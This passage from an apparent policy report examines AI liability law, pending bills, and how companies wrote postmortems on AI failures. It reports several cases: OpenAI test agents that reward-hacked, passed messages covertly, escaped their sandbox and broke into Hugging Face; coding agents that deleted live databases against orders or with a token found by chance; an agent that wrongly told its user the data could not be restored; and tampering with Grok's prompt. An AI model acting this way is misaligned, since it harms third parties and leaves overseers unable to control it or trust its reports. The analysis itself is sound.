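| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net saving |
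|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 customers add approvals | $2.4 million | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| Developer's fix, if it always works | $1 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| Developer's fix, if it stops 60% of deletions | $1 million | $2.4 million | $1.4 million |

The result depends on how well retraining works. If it stops only 60% of deletions, as in the last row, the approvals save slightly more overall. A trial about one lost database may never establish that percentage, and the developer may not know it either.

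Both the customer and the developer in this example were careless under the usual test. Some American judges ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent, an approach named after Judge Learned Hand. The customer skipped a $6,000 precaution against an expected loss of $10,000, and the developer skipped a $1 million precaution against an expected loss of $4 million to its customers. A jury would then have to split the blame, and might give the customer the larger share because the customer's mistake was more visible.

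The Benavides case is similar. Neither side seriously disputed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. But Tesla could have restricted Autopilot on unsuitable roads for every driver, and its cars already used their location to limit speed. Calabresi's test would probably have put more of the loss on Tesla than the jury's percentages did, unless the restriction had made many ordinary journeys less safe.

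### What a verdict leaves out

Jurors can assign a share of the fault only to people and companies that the lawyers identify as possibly responsible. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, but Florida lets a defendant argue that an absent person was partly at fault, so the jury could still assign him a share. Nobody else received a share of the fault for the crash. In Mobley's case, the employers who chose and configured the software are not defendants, so a judgment against Workday would not determine their share of responsibility for the rejections.

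Settlements leave even less information. If Tesla had accepted the $60 million deal, there would have been no percentages of fault. The Garcia case was the best-known test of whether a supplier of AI technology shares responsibility for an app. It settled without a finding on what Google had supplied or whether the app had contributed to the boy's death.

When courts do assign percentages, they divide fault rather than measure how much difference each party made. Tesla was assigned 33% of the fault, but on the plaintiffs' theory, either a better Autopilot or an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash altogether, not just cut its risk by a third. Causal contributions like these can add up to more than 100%, and calculating them requires different formulas.

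Who pays also depends on who was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover no damages, so Tesla could have owed nothing if McGee had been the only person injured. Counting the cases that developers lose is therefore a poor way to estimate how often their products contribute to harm.

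### Claims over AI agents

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents that act on their own. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts, which it had been logging into at their owners' request. The users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. The case had reached a federal appeals court by June, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Perplexity could not shift responsibility to the users for instructing the agent, but the court did not have to divide a loss because the dispute was about unauthorised access.

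The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to adapt existing law, according to a PYMNTS summary of its analysis. Judges are unlikely to treat an agent as a legal person, and will ask whether the company or individual that deployed it authorised what it did. Injured people can also claim that the agent was defective. Florida's attorney general has used that theory against OpenAI, while also asking the appeals court to throw out the defect verdict against Tesla. The firm thinks the hardest cases will involve chains of agents from several vendors, and that there have been few of these so far.

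California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out an argument like Air Canada's. The law still allows ordinary arguments about causation and comparative fault, so a deployer can blame the developer, and the developer can blame the user.

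Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, is less confident that existing law is enough and sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. The four cases support that concern. Moffatt shows that a deployer can lose quickly and cheaply, without anyone examining the software. A plaintiff suing the developer of a general-purpose model used in another company's agent would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the loss. The companies being sued hold most of the test results and logs needed to prove this.

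## Whom the liability proposals would make pay

People harmed by an AI system often can't prove what went wrong inside it, and legislators have proposed several ways to address this. Most of the proposals would make it easier to win damages from the developer, either by dropping the need to prove carelessness or by letting a court presume a link that the harmed person can't prove. A few would protect the developer instead. So far only a European directive has become law.

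### Europe's revised product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. As in American product claims, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful.

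The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive adds several presumptions. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the injured person establishes a defect and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

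Another rule, especially well suited to AI, covers cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant may then only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely, according to the news site EUbusiness. This would change little in American courts, where "more likely than not" is already enough, but it could matter a lot in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced.

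Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, then puts it on the market or into service, is treated as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't change. If a firm retrains a general-purpose model to give dietary advice and sells the result, it is liable for bad advice that the retraining caused. The original developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. But giving an agent a password or broad permissions probably isn't a modification, so most deployers fall outside the directive, which is based on the assumption that whoever built or rebuilt the product controls the risk.

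Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, property damage or the loss of data they don't use for work. A family might recover something if their AI agent deleted their photographs, but Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive against OpenAI. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may well use this defence when a model behaves in a way no one had seen before.

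In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product law misses. It would have covered negligence claims by businesses as well as individuals, against deployers as well as developers. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant broke a duty of care and that the AI's output led to the harm. The court would then have presumed a link between the breach and the output if one was likely. For example, a patient who showed that a hospital had ignored a diagnostic tool's instructions might not have had to prove how this changed the diagnosis. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

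Members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had got into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, one of those members. Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss have made similar complaints. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said repeatedly at a Dublin summit in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act lets the Commission demand information and impose fines, but a fine doesn't compensate the organisations whose systems the agents broke into.

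### American bills that would charge developers

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, is the most complete American scheme. An injured person or business could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue without proving carelessness, on the grounds that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Financial loss alone would count as harm, which it does not under the European directive. The bill defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would struggle to argue that it had not designed the behaviour.

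A court could infer a defect from the accident itself, without anyone identifying the fault in the model. It could do so only if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes don't fully explain this one. An agent's deletion of a live database might qualify, but courts have seen too few such accidents to know what ordinarily causes them. The proposal is also loosely drafted, because it attaches the inference to claims about careless design, when it would be more useful in claims that need no proof of carelessness.

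Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer could be sued and was able to pay. AWS's failings in the Kiro outage, which were broad permissions and the lack of a second approver, are neither modification nor intentional misuse. A victim might still bring a negligence claim under state law, because the bill overrides only conflicting state laws.

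If the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. Suppose a start-up's faulty agent causes a $2 million loss and the start-up goes bankrupt. The deployer could owe the full $2 million even if it had followed every instruction, and its right to recover the money from the start-up would be worth little. The bill is based on the assumption that the developer controls nearly all the risk, but it makes the deployer guarantee the damages the developer owes. Joint and several liability involves the same trade-off, which is hard on a small business that can't judge a supplier's finances any better than it can judge the supplier's models.

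The bill would also make some contract terms unenforceable, including those that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. That threatens the arbitration clauses in developers' standard terms and perhaps their liability caps of twelve months' fees, although a judge would have to decide when a cap is unreasonable. By August 2026 the bill had gained two more sponsors but had not had a recorded vote, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes another Senate draft that has very similar liability rules and would also override state AI regulation.

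Newer proposals focus on agents that harm outsiders. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, sets a different test for each party. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

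This standard is stricter for developers than for operators, since a deployer that never thought about the danger wouldn't meet the knowledge test. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when the models broke into Hugging Face, so it could hardly have denied knowing about it. The dispute would have been over whether its sandbox was a reasonable safeguard.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Taking reasonable care would not protect the developer, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wu (2026) first reported the draft on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

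The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, has a similar aim. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan on 19 November and promised "civil penalties for violations" but gave no details on private claims. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say the draft that followed would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". Courts would have to decide whose intention counts. If a user tells an agent to get some data "by any means" and it breaks into a server, the developer will say that the user intended something like this, and the user will deny it.

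### Bills that would protect developers

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer must publish a description of the model's training data, test results and limitations, along with its "model specification". The specification includes hidden system prompts, instructions to human raters, and the document that guides the model's training. The developer must also tell professionals how the product is known to fail.

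A patient whose doctor relied on a wrong answer from an AI could then sue only the doctor, unless the developer had acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. The bill's premise is that an informed professional controls the risk. According to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Sen. Cynthia Lummis' office, professionals would keep their duty to verify outputs and "stand behind the advice they deliver".

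That is a reasonable bargain for a contract clause that a lawyer can read and correct, but less so for a scan in which the software detects patterns that no radiologist can check. The disclosures would help in either case, because investigators now have to guess at much of this information. But a developer that fails to report a newly discovered flaw within 30 days loses its immunity only if that failure caused the harm, so the patient may still have to prove what the doctor would have done if warned. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

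Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage to property rights. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting alone in a way that would be a crime for a human. The developer would escape liability if it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report of its test results.

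The threshold has the strange result that victims could sue a careless developer over 99 casualties but not over 100. Limiting liability for disasters has precedents, such as the American law on nuclear accidents, but that law also requires reactor operators to pay into insurance that compensates the victims. SB 3444 has no such fund. Under the bill, a developer has done enough once it writes down sensible precautions and follows them, and the victims bear the remaining risk.

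OpenAI supported the bill, according to the trade site PPC Land. The Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. In July the governor signed a different law, SB 315, which gives individuals no right to sue, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains.

A model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses almost the same threshold for the opposite purpose. Under *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would owe compensation for any catastrophe its model caused, even if nobody could prove a defect. A hundred deaths would be enough to count as a catastrophe. Deployers and users would be exempt, and contracts that make them indemnify the developer would be void. But if the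 developer couldn't pay, the bill would give victims no claim against a solvent deployer.

### The administration's turn to liability

The Trump administration has taken several positions that are hard to reconcile. In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. The proposal is based on the assumption that the third party controls the risk, and it would have protected developers from some state laws.

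By autumn, officials were promoting liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than regulation. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the president also said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

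On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force threatened consequences but didn't specify them.

One way to divide liability is to hold developers responsible for what models do by themselves and users responsible for crimes they commit with models. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts that models do much by themselves. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) summarises his remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September. Ferguson resisted descriptions of agents that "break loose", and said that when companies had blamed systems beyond human control, later reviews of the logs found that the systems had been following someone's instructions.

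Ferguson's comparison with ordinary tools is a useful check on companies' excuses, but it works badly when an instruction leaves the method open. OpenAI told its agents to solve a hacking test, and they broke into Hugging Face to do it. Because OpenAI had also built the models, it would have been held responsible under either Ferguson's principle or a rule making developers liable. But if a deployer's employee asks an agent to repair a system and the agent deletes it, the principle would hold the employee responsible, even though the employee may have had no reason to expect this. Ferguson made these remarks at a conference, and they have no legal force.

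Several experts doubt that current law is strong enough to support the administration's approach. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent's hacking when no human intended it. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable under existing law. That could happen if the developer and the deployer had both been reasonably careful and nobody could identify a defect. The CLAIM Act would fill that gap. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

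| Proposal | Who would pay | What the claimant must prove | Main defence or limit | Who it assumes controls the risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, component maker or modifier | Defect, harm and causal link, with presumptions | Undiscoverable defect; individuals only | Whoever built or rebuilt the product | Applies from 9 December |
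| EU AI Liability Directive | Careless developer or deployer | Fault, and harm from the output | Rebutting the presumed link | Either party | Withdrawn |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; sometimes deployer | Carelessness, broken promise or defect, and causation | Harm came solely from a modification | Mostly the developer | Introduced; no vote by August |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator, for hacking | Knowledge; for developers, also poor safeguards | Reasonable safeguards, for developers | Both | Introduced |
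| CLAIM Act | Developer | Harm to a third party, but not carelessness | Reasonable care is no defence | Developer | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer | A model's unintended action against a third party | Presumably, that someone intended the action | Developer | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developer | The model caused a catastrophe | Harm below the threshold | Developer | Model text for states |
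| RISE Act | The professional, under existing law | Malpractice | Developer immune if it disclosed enough and wasn't reckless | Informed professional | In committee in June |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Not the developer, for the largest harms | Intent, recklessness or missing safety documents | Published protocol and report | A developer, only up to its published precautions | Back in committee since May |
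| White House framework | The third party who broke the law | Depends on the law broken | States could not penalise the developer | The wrongdoer | Recommendation to Congress |

### Changing the model and knowing the setting

The argument for making developers pay is that only they can change the model. Arguing for a second model bill, which would classify frontier models as products, the Future of Life Institute says that developers have "exclusive control" over design, training data and testing, while deployers have "little ability to test or fix the underlying model". This is true of models that customers reach over the internet, but less so of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The institute's catastrophe bill would still hold developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from modified copies for five years after release, although developers cannot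 recall those copies.

Deployers know the setting in which an agent works. Hennis gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent edit its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent merges the records of two different customers and loses one customer's history. The developer might have supplied faulty matching software, but the team gave the agent access, skipped the review and never tested its instruction. No developer could have known that this database had no second check.

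Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, avoids part of this dispute. The claimant doesn't have to show what a careful developer would have done, and so avoids needing the developer's internal records for that purpose. But the claimant must still connect the model's behaviour to the harm and, under most product rules, prove a defect, which can bring back the argument about care. In a design claim under the AI LEAD Act, for instance, the claimant normally must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so the court must consider what the developer could feasibly have built.

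Strict liability may also raise prices. Take the coding agent whose 400 customers each expect to lose $10,000 a year to deleted databases. Suppose the developer spends $1 million on retraining, which prevents 60% of the deletions and counts as reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the customers bear the remaining $1.6 million in losses. Under strict liability, the developer bears them and has to charge each customer about $4,000 more to break even.

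On average, customers are no worse off, because the higher price replaces losses they would have suffered anyway. But a customer that uses the agent only on test data pays the extra $4,000 and gets no benefit. Another customer, whose databases are worth ten times the average, has expected losses of $40,000 a year. It could prevent them by paying an employee $6,000 to approve deletions, but it has little reason to do so if the developer will cover the losses. Courts can fix this by reducing the award to a careless customer, as the European directive allows. The AI LEAD Act has no express rule to this effect. Any such reduction also brings back the dispute over what the developer and the customer each should have done.

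The case for strict liability is stronger when the victim is an outsider. Hugging Face could not restrict the permissions of OpenAI's agents or make anyone review their actions, so a promise of compensation would hardly have made it careless. The CLAIM and SAFE drafts are right to concentrate on third parties. But if a deployer supervises an agent badly and only the developer pays, the deployer has little reason to improve. The developer would need a right to recover part of the compensation from a careless deployer. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill allows such claims between developers but exempts deployers.

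Strict liability could also slow releases, since a developer that pays for all the harm will hold back a model if it expects the compensation to exceed the profit. Sometimes the rule is meant to do this. However, a developer doesn't collect all the benefits its customers get from a model, so it might also hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Regulators could partly address this by letting the developer release the model first to customers with good safeguards, but someone would have to check those safeguards.

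## How companies assign cause in their own postmortems

After an AI failure, many companies publish a postmortem, a written account of what went wrong and what they will change. As with mandatory reports, the author has a stake in who gets blamed. Both the format and the rule that a postmortem should not blame anyone come from software operations, the work of keeping large websites running.

### Blameless postmortems

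John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised postmortems that don't blame individuals in "Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture" (2012), borrowing from safety research in aviation and medicine. An engineer who broke the site would explain, without fear of punishment, what they had done, seen and expected to happen. The postmortem would then describe the conditions that made the mistake easy. For example, it would report that the test and live databases had almost the same name and that the delete command required no confirmation, rather than that Sam deleted the wrong database. Google taught a similar method in its 2016 book "Site Reliability Engineering".

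The main benefit of blameless postmortems is that people report more errors. In a 1996 paper, Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that those with more approachable nurse managers had recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to mention them. Eight units is a small sample, but aviation regulators acted on the same idea when they had NASA collect voluntary safety reports.

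The drawback of this rule is that a postmortem may not say who was responsible. For example, a manager may have refused a request to give the databases clearer names. People inside the company can find that out even if the postmortem omits it, but outsiders can't. When the company publishes the postmortem, the rule that protects engineers from their employer can therefore also protect the company from outside blame.

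### The stopping rule

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Suppose an agent deletes a database because it found a password that grants broad access. An employee had left the password in a file, and the hosting company had made such passwords the easiest kind to create because customers like a quick set-up.

In "Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents" (1990), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that where an investigation stops tracing causes depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to assign responsibility stops at a person who made a mistake while in control of their actions, and someone who wants to improve the system stops at a cause they know how to fix. By the same reasoning, a company postmortem ends at a cause its author can accept or fix.

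A company can honestly stop asking "why?" in a postmortem when it reaches causes it can't do much about, such as human nature or the economics of web hosting. Stopping becomes a problem when the author knows the next answer, or could easily find it, and leaves it out.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's 37-page postmortem covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had set many agents to work on a hacking test called ExploitGym, each meant to work alone and offline. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, and got into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model did most of this. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days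 later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named the reduced safeguards, an unknown flaw in another company's software, and models that were "hyperfocused" on the test, but did not mention earlier warnings. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the announcement PR first and "a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* In its August report, OpenAI said much more about its own decisions, admitting that its training had rewarded similar cheating and that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in.

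OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July it said they had broken in to steal the test's solutions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied OpenAI's August report, said that many agents already had the right answers but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had got them. Anyone who classified the incident using the July account would have recorded a motive that was at best incomplete.

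### Lessons for security and lessons for alignment

The report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). The security chapter is mostly advice to the rest of the industry. OpenAI tells organisations to expect attackers that work the way its agents did, warns that criminals will copy the approach, and recommends several independent layers of defence. It describes its own specific weaknesses, such as giving agents in many separate runs the same login for the internal service, in the chronology instead.

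OpenAI is more critical of itself in the alignment chapter. It says that the agents were "reward hacking", or earning the reward for a task without doing it in the intended way, and that some had learned this in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. Agents also probed off-limits infrastructure more often over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model. No outsider could have known this without access to OpenAI's training records.

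But neither chapter covers decisions by OpenAI's staff and managers, such as which tasks to set and how long to let the models persist. OpenAI attributes the models' misbehaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and the people who built the test had said that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that being stuck mattered, though it doesn't show that the tasks were impossible. An agent that solves its task quickly also has less time to find a message board.

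OpenAI discusses this under "persistence", which treats it as a trait of the model. OpenAI could equally have treated it as a lesson about test design, because it ran tasks that might have no solution and gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy. Its main remedy is to train models to stop and say when a task is broken. That would help with broken tasks everywhere, including customers' tasks, but screening the test for them would also have been worthwhile.

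### Safeguards that were switched off

Besides turning off the hacking filters, OpenAI left out the standard instructions and automatic reviewer that its coding product uses. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the product's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack off-limits systems by more than 99%. OpenAI presents this result partly as reassurance for customers. The result also suggests that OpenAI's choice to leave out the instructions and software made a large difference to the break-in.

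The test ran without filters because OpenAI needed to measure the models' full ability, and a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. That reason doesn't account for the lack of monitors. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it could have run during the test without lowering any model's score. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had concentrated such monitoring on other work, particularly its internal coding agents, and doesn't explain why it left out a test designed to bring out dangerous behaviour.

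### Missed warnings

OpenAI had three chances to notice the problem before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an internal service as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the hacking test that were using the service in the same way. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the service offline, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet again.

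OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response in early July. The on-call staff had identified the board in June, but that information didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI doesn't name the on-call staff, which is fair, because they may have followed their instructions exactly. But it also doesn't say what those instructions were, why the June finding went no further, or who approved restarting the test. It could have answered these questions using job titles, without exposing anyone. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

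OpenAI published a technical report and a post on 26 August, but only in the post did it admit that it fell short of what it should have done. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post it wrote that they "should have" and that weaknesses in the response "also contributed to this incident". Lawyers may have influenced the report's more cautious wording. Outside counsel took part in the response, and OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, the security firm that checked its findings, to assist the lawyers. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

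### What outsiders could not check

Fortune (2026) reported that in July executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI answered that question in some depth in its August post, quoting the agents' reasoning. One agent's reasoning described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the agent continued.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, identified a more important gap. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and did not respond when asked about it. The break-in is mainly evidence about the models if the prompt told them to stay within the test, but the people who wrote the prompt bear more of the responsibility if it told them to succeed by any available route. Another agent recognised in its reasoning that its instructions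 covered the test's target and not Hugging Face, which hints at what the prompt said, but an agent's paraphrase is a poor substitute for the prompt itself.

Forlini also found the report much less technical than Hugging Face's postmortem, which included code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face could publish that evidence with less risk to its reputation because it was the victim.

OpenAI invited outside reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the models' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excludes the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response, including the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

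METR had wanted a wider inquiry. Weeks earlier, it had proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents and ask, among other things, whether the developer's remedies would address the root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access they would need, including interviews with staff and searches of the training data. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI, though METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take months.

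### Three explanations for Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, its chatbot on Musk's social network X. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin publicly blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that the change was unapproved. This is the opposite of a blameless postmortem, and it shows why engineers wanted one. Babuschkin identified a culprit but did not explain how a single employee could rewrite the instructions of a public product.

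In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said someone had "circumvented" its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its prompts and stop employees from changing them without review. These measures addressed the question left open by its February explanation, but xAI still did not say who had made the change or why.

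In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). xAI also ran experiments on the prompt to find which lines caused the behaviour. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it identified, including an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

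These experiments are better evidence than most postmortems offer. They support the claim that the lines made a difference, but they don't rule out the model as another cause. xAI said the lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values", and another model might have followed the same lines without praising Hitler. Musk's explanation, three days before xAI's apology, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which sounds like a description of the model. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), outside experts said that both the training and the instructions had probably contributed. xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the incident, so a cause outside the model was also more convenient for the company.

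xAI removed the old code that had brought the lines back, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. But old code contains only what somebody once put there. Days before the incident, xAI had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, so the harmful lines resembled its policy at the time.

### Two deleted databases

xAI controlled the model, the prompt and the product. In two cases involving coding agents, customers and suppliers each controlled part of the system and gave their own accounts.

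In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which also hosted the application. The agent deleted his live database during a "code freeze", when he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin blamed the product, asking how anyone could use it if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database" (The Stack). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, agreed that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its recovery system and developing a planning-only mode for the agent (Fortune, 2025). Masad also promised a refund and a full postmortem (NDTV). He named a fault in Replit's own design rather than blaming Lemkin for trusting an experimental tool with live data.

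In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had run into a login problem during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data. Crane called this "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Cursor had advertised protection against destructive actions. Railway had deleted the data without asking for confirmation and had kept the backups in the same place as the data.

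Crane's company had stored the token where the agent could find it, and the company's latest usable backup was three months old. Crane says in defence that Railway never warned customers how much power the token carried, but quotes a sentence in Railway's documentation that did warn them about the backups. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), begins with the agent, which "decided that deletion was a reasonable step". Railway then says that the customer's token had the widest possible access, although narrower ones were available. Crane had said that tokens could not be limited to one environment, such as testing, but Railway says that one kind could. Railway also admits that its set-up process made the powerful token the easiest to create, and that requests from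 software skipped the 48-hour delay that protected website users. It has since added the delay to those requests. It also recovered the data, so the loss Crane described was temporary.

Both customers asked the agent to explain its actions. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", and Crane presents a similar reply from Cursor as a written confession. These statements are weak evidence because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the action. Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

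### Where the accounts stop

| Author and position | Causes named | Where the account stops | Who controls that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer and deployer | Cheating rewarded in training, unsolved tasks, persistence, agents' messages, missing safeguards, software flaws, slow escalation | Training, safeguards and response process | OpenAI |
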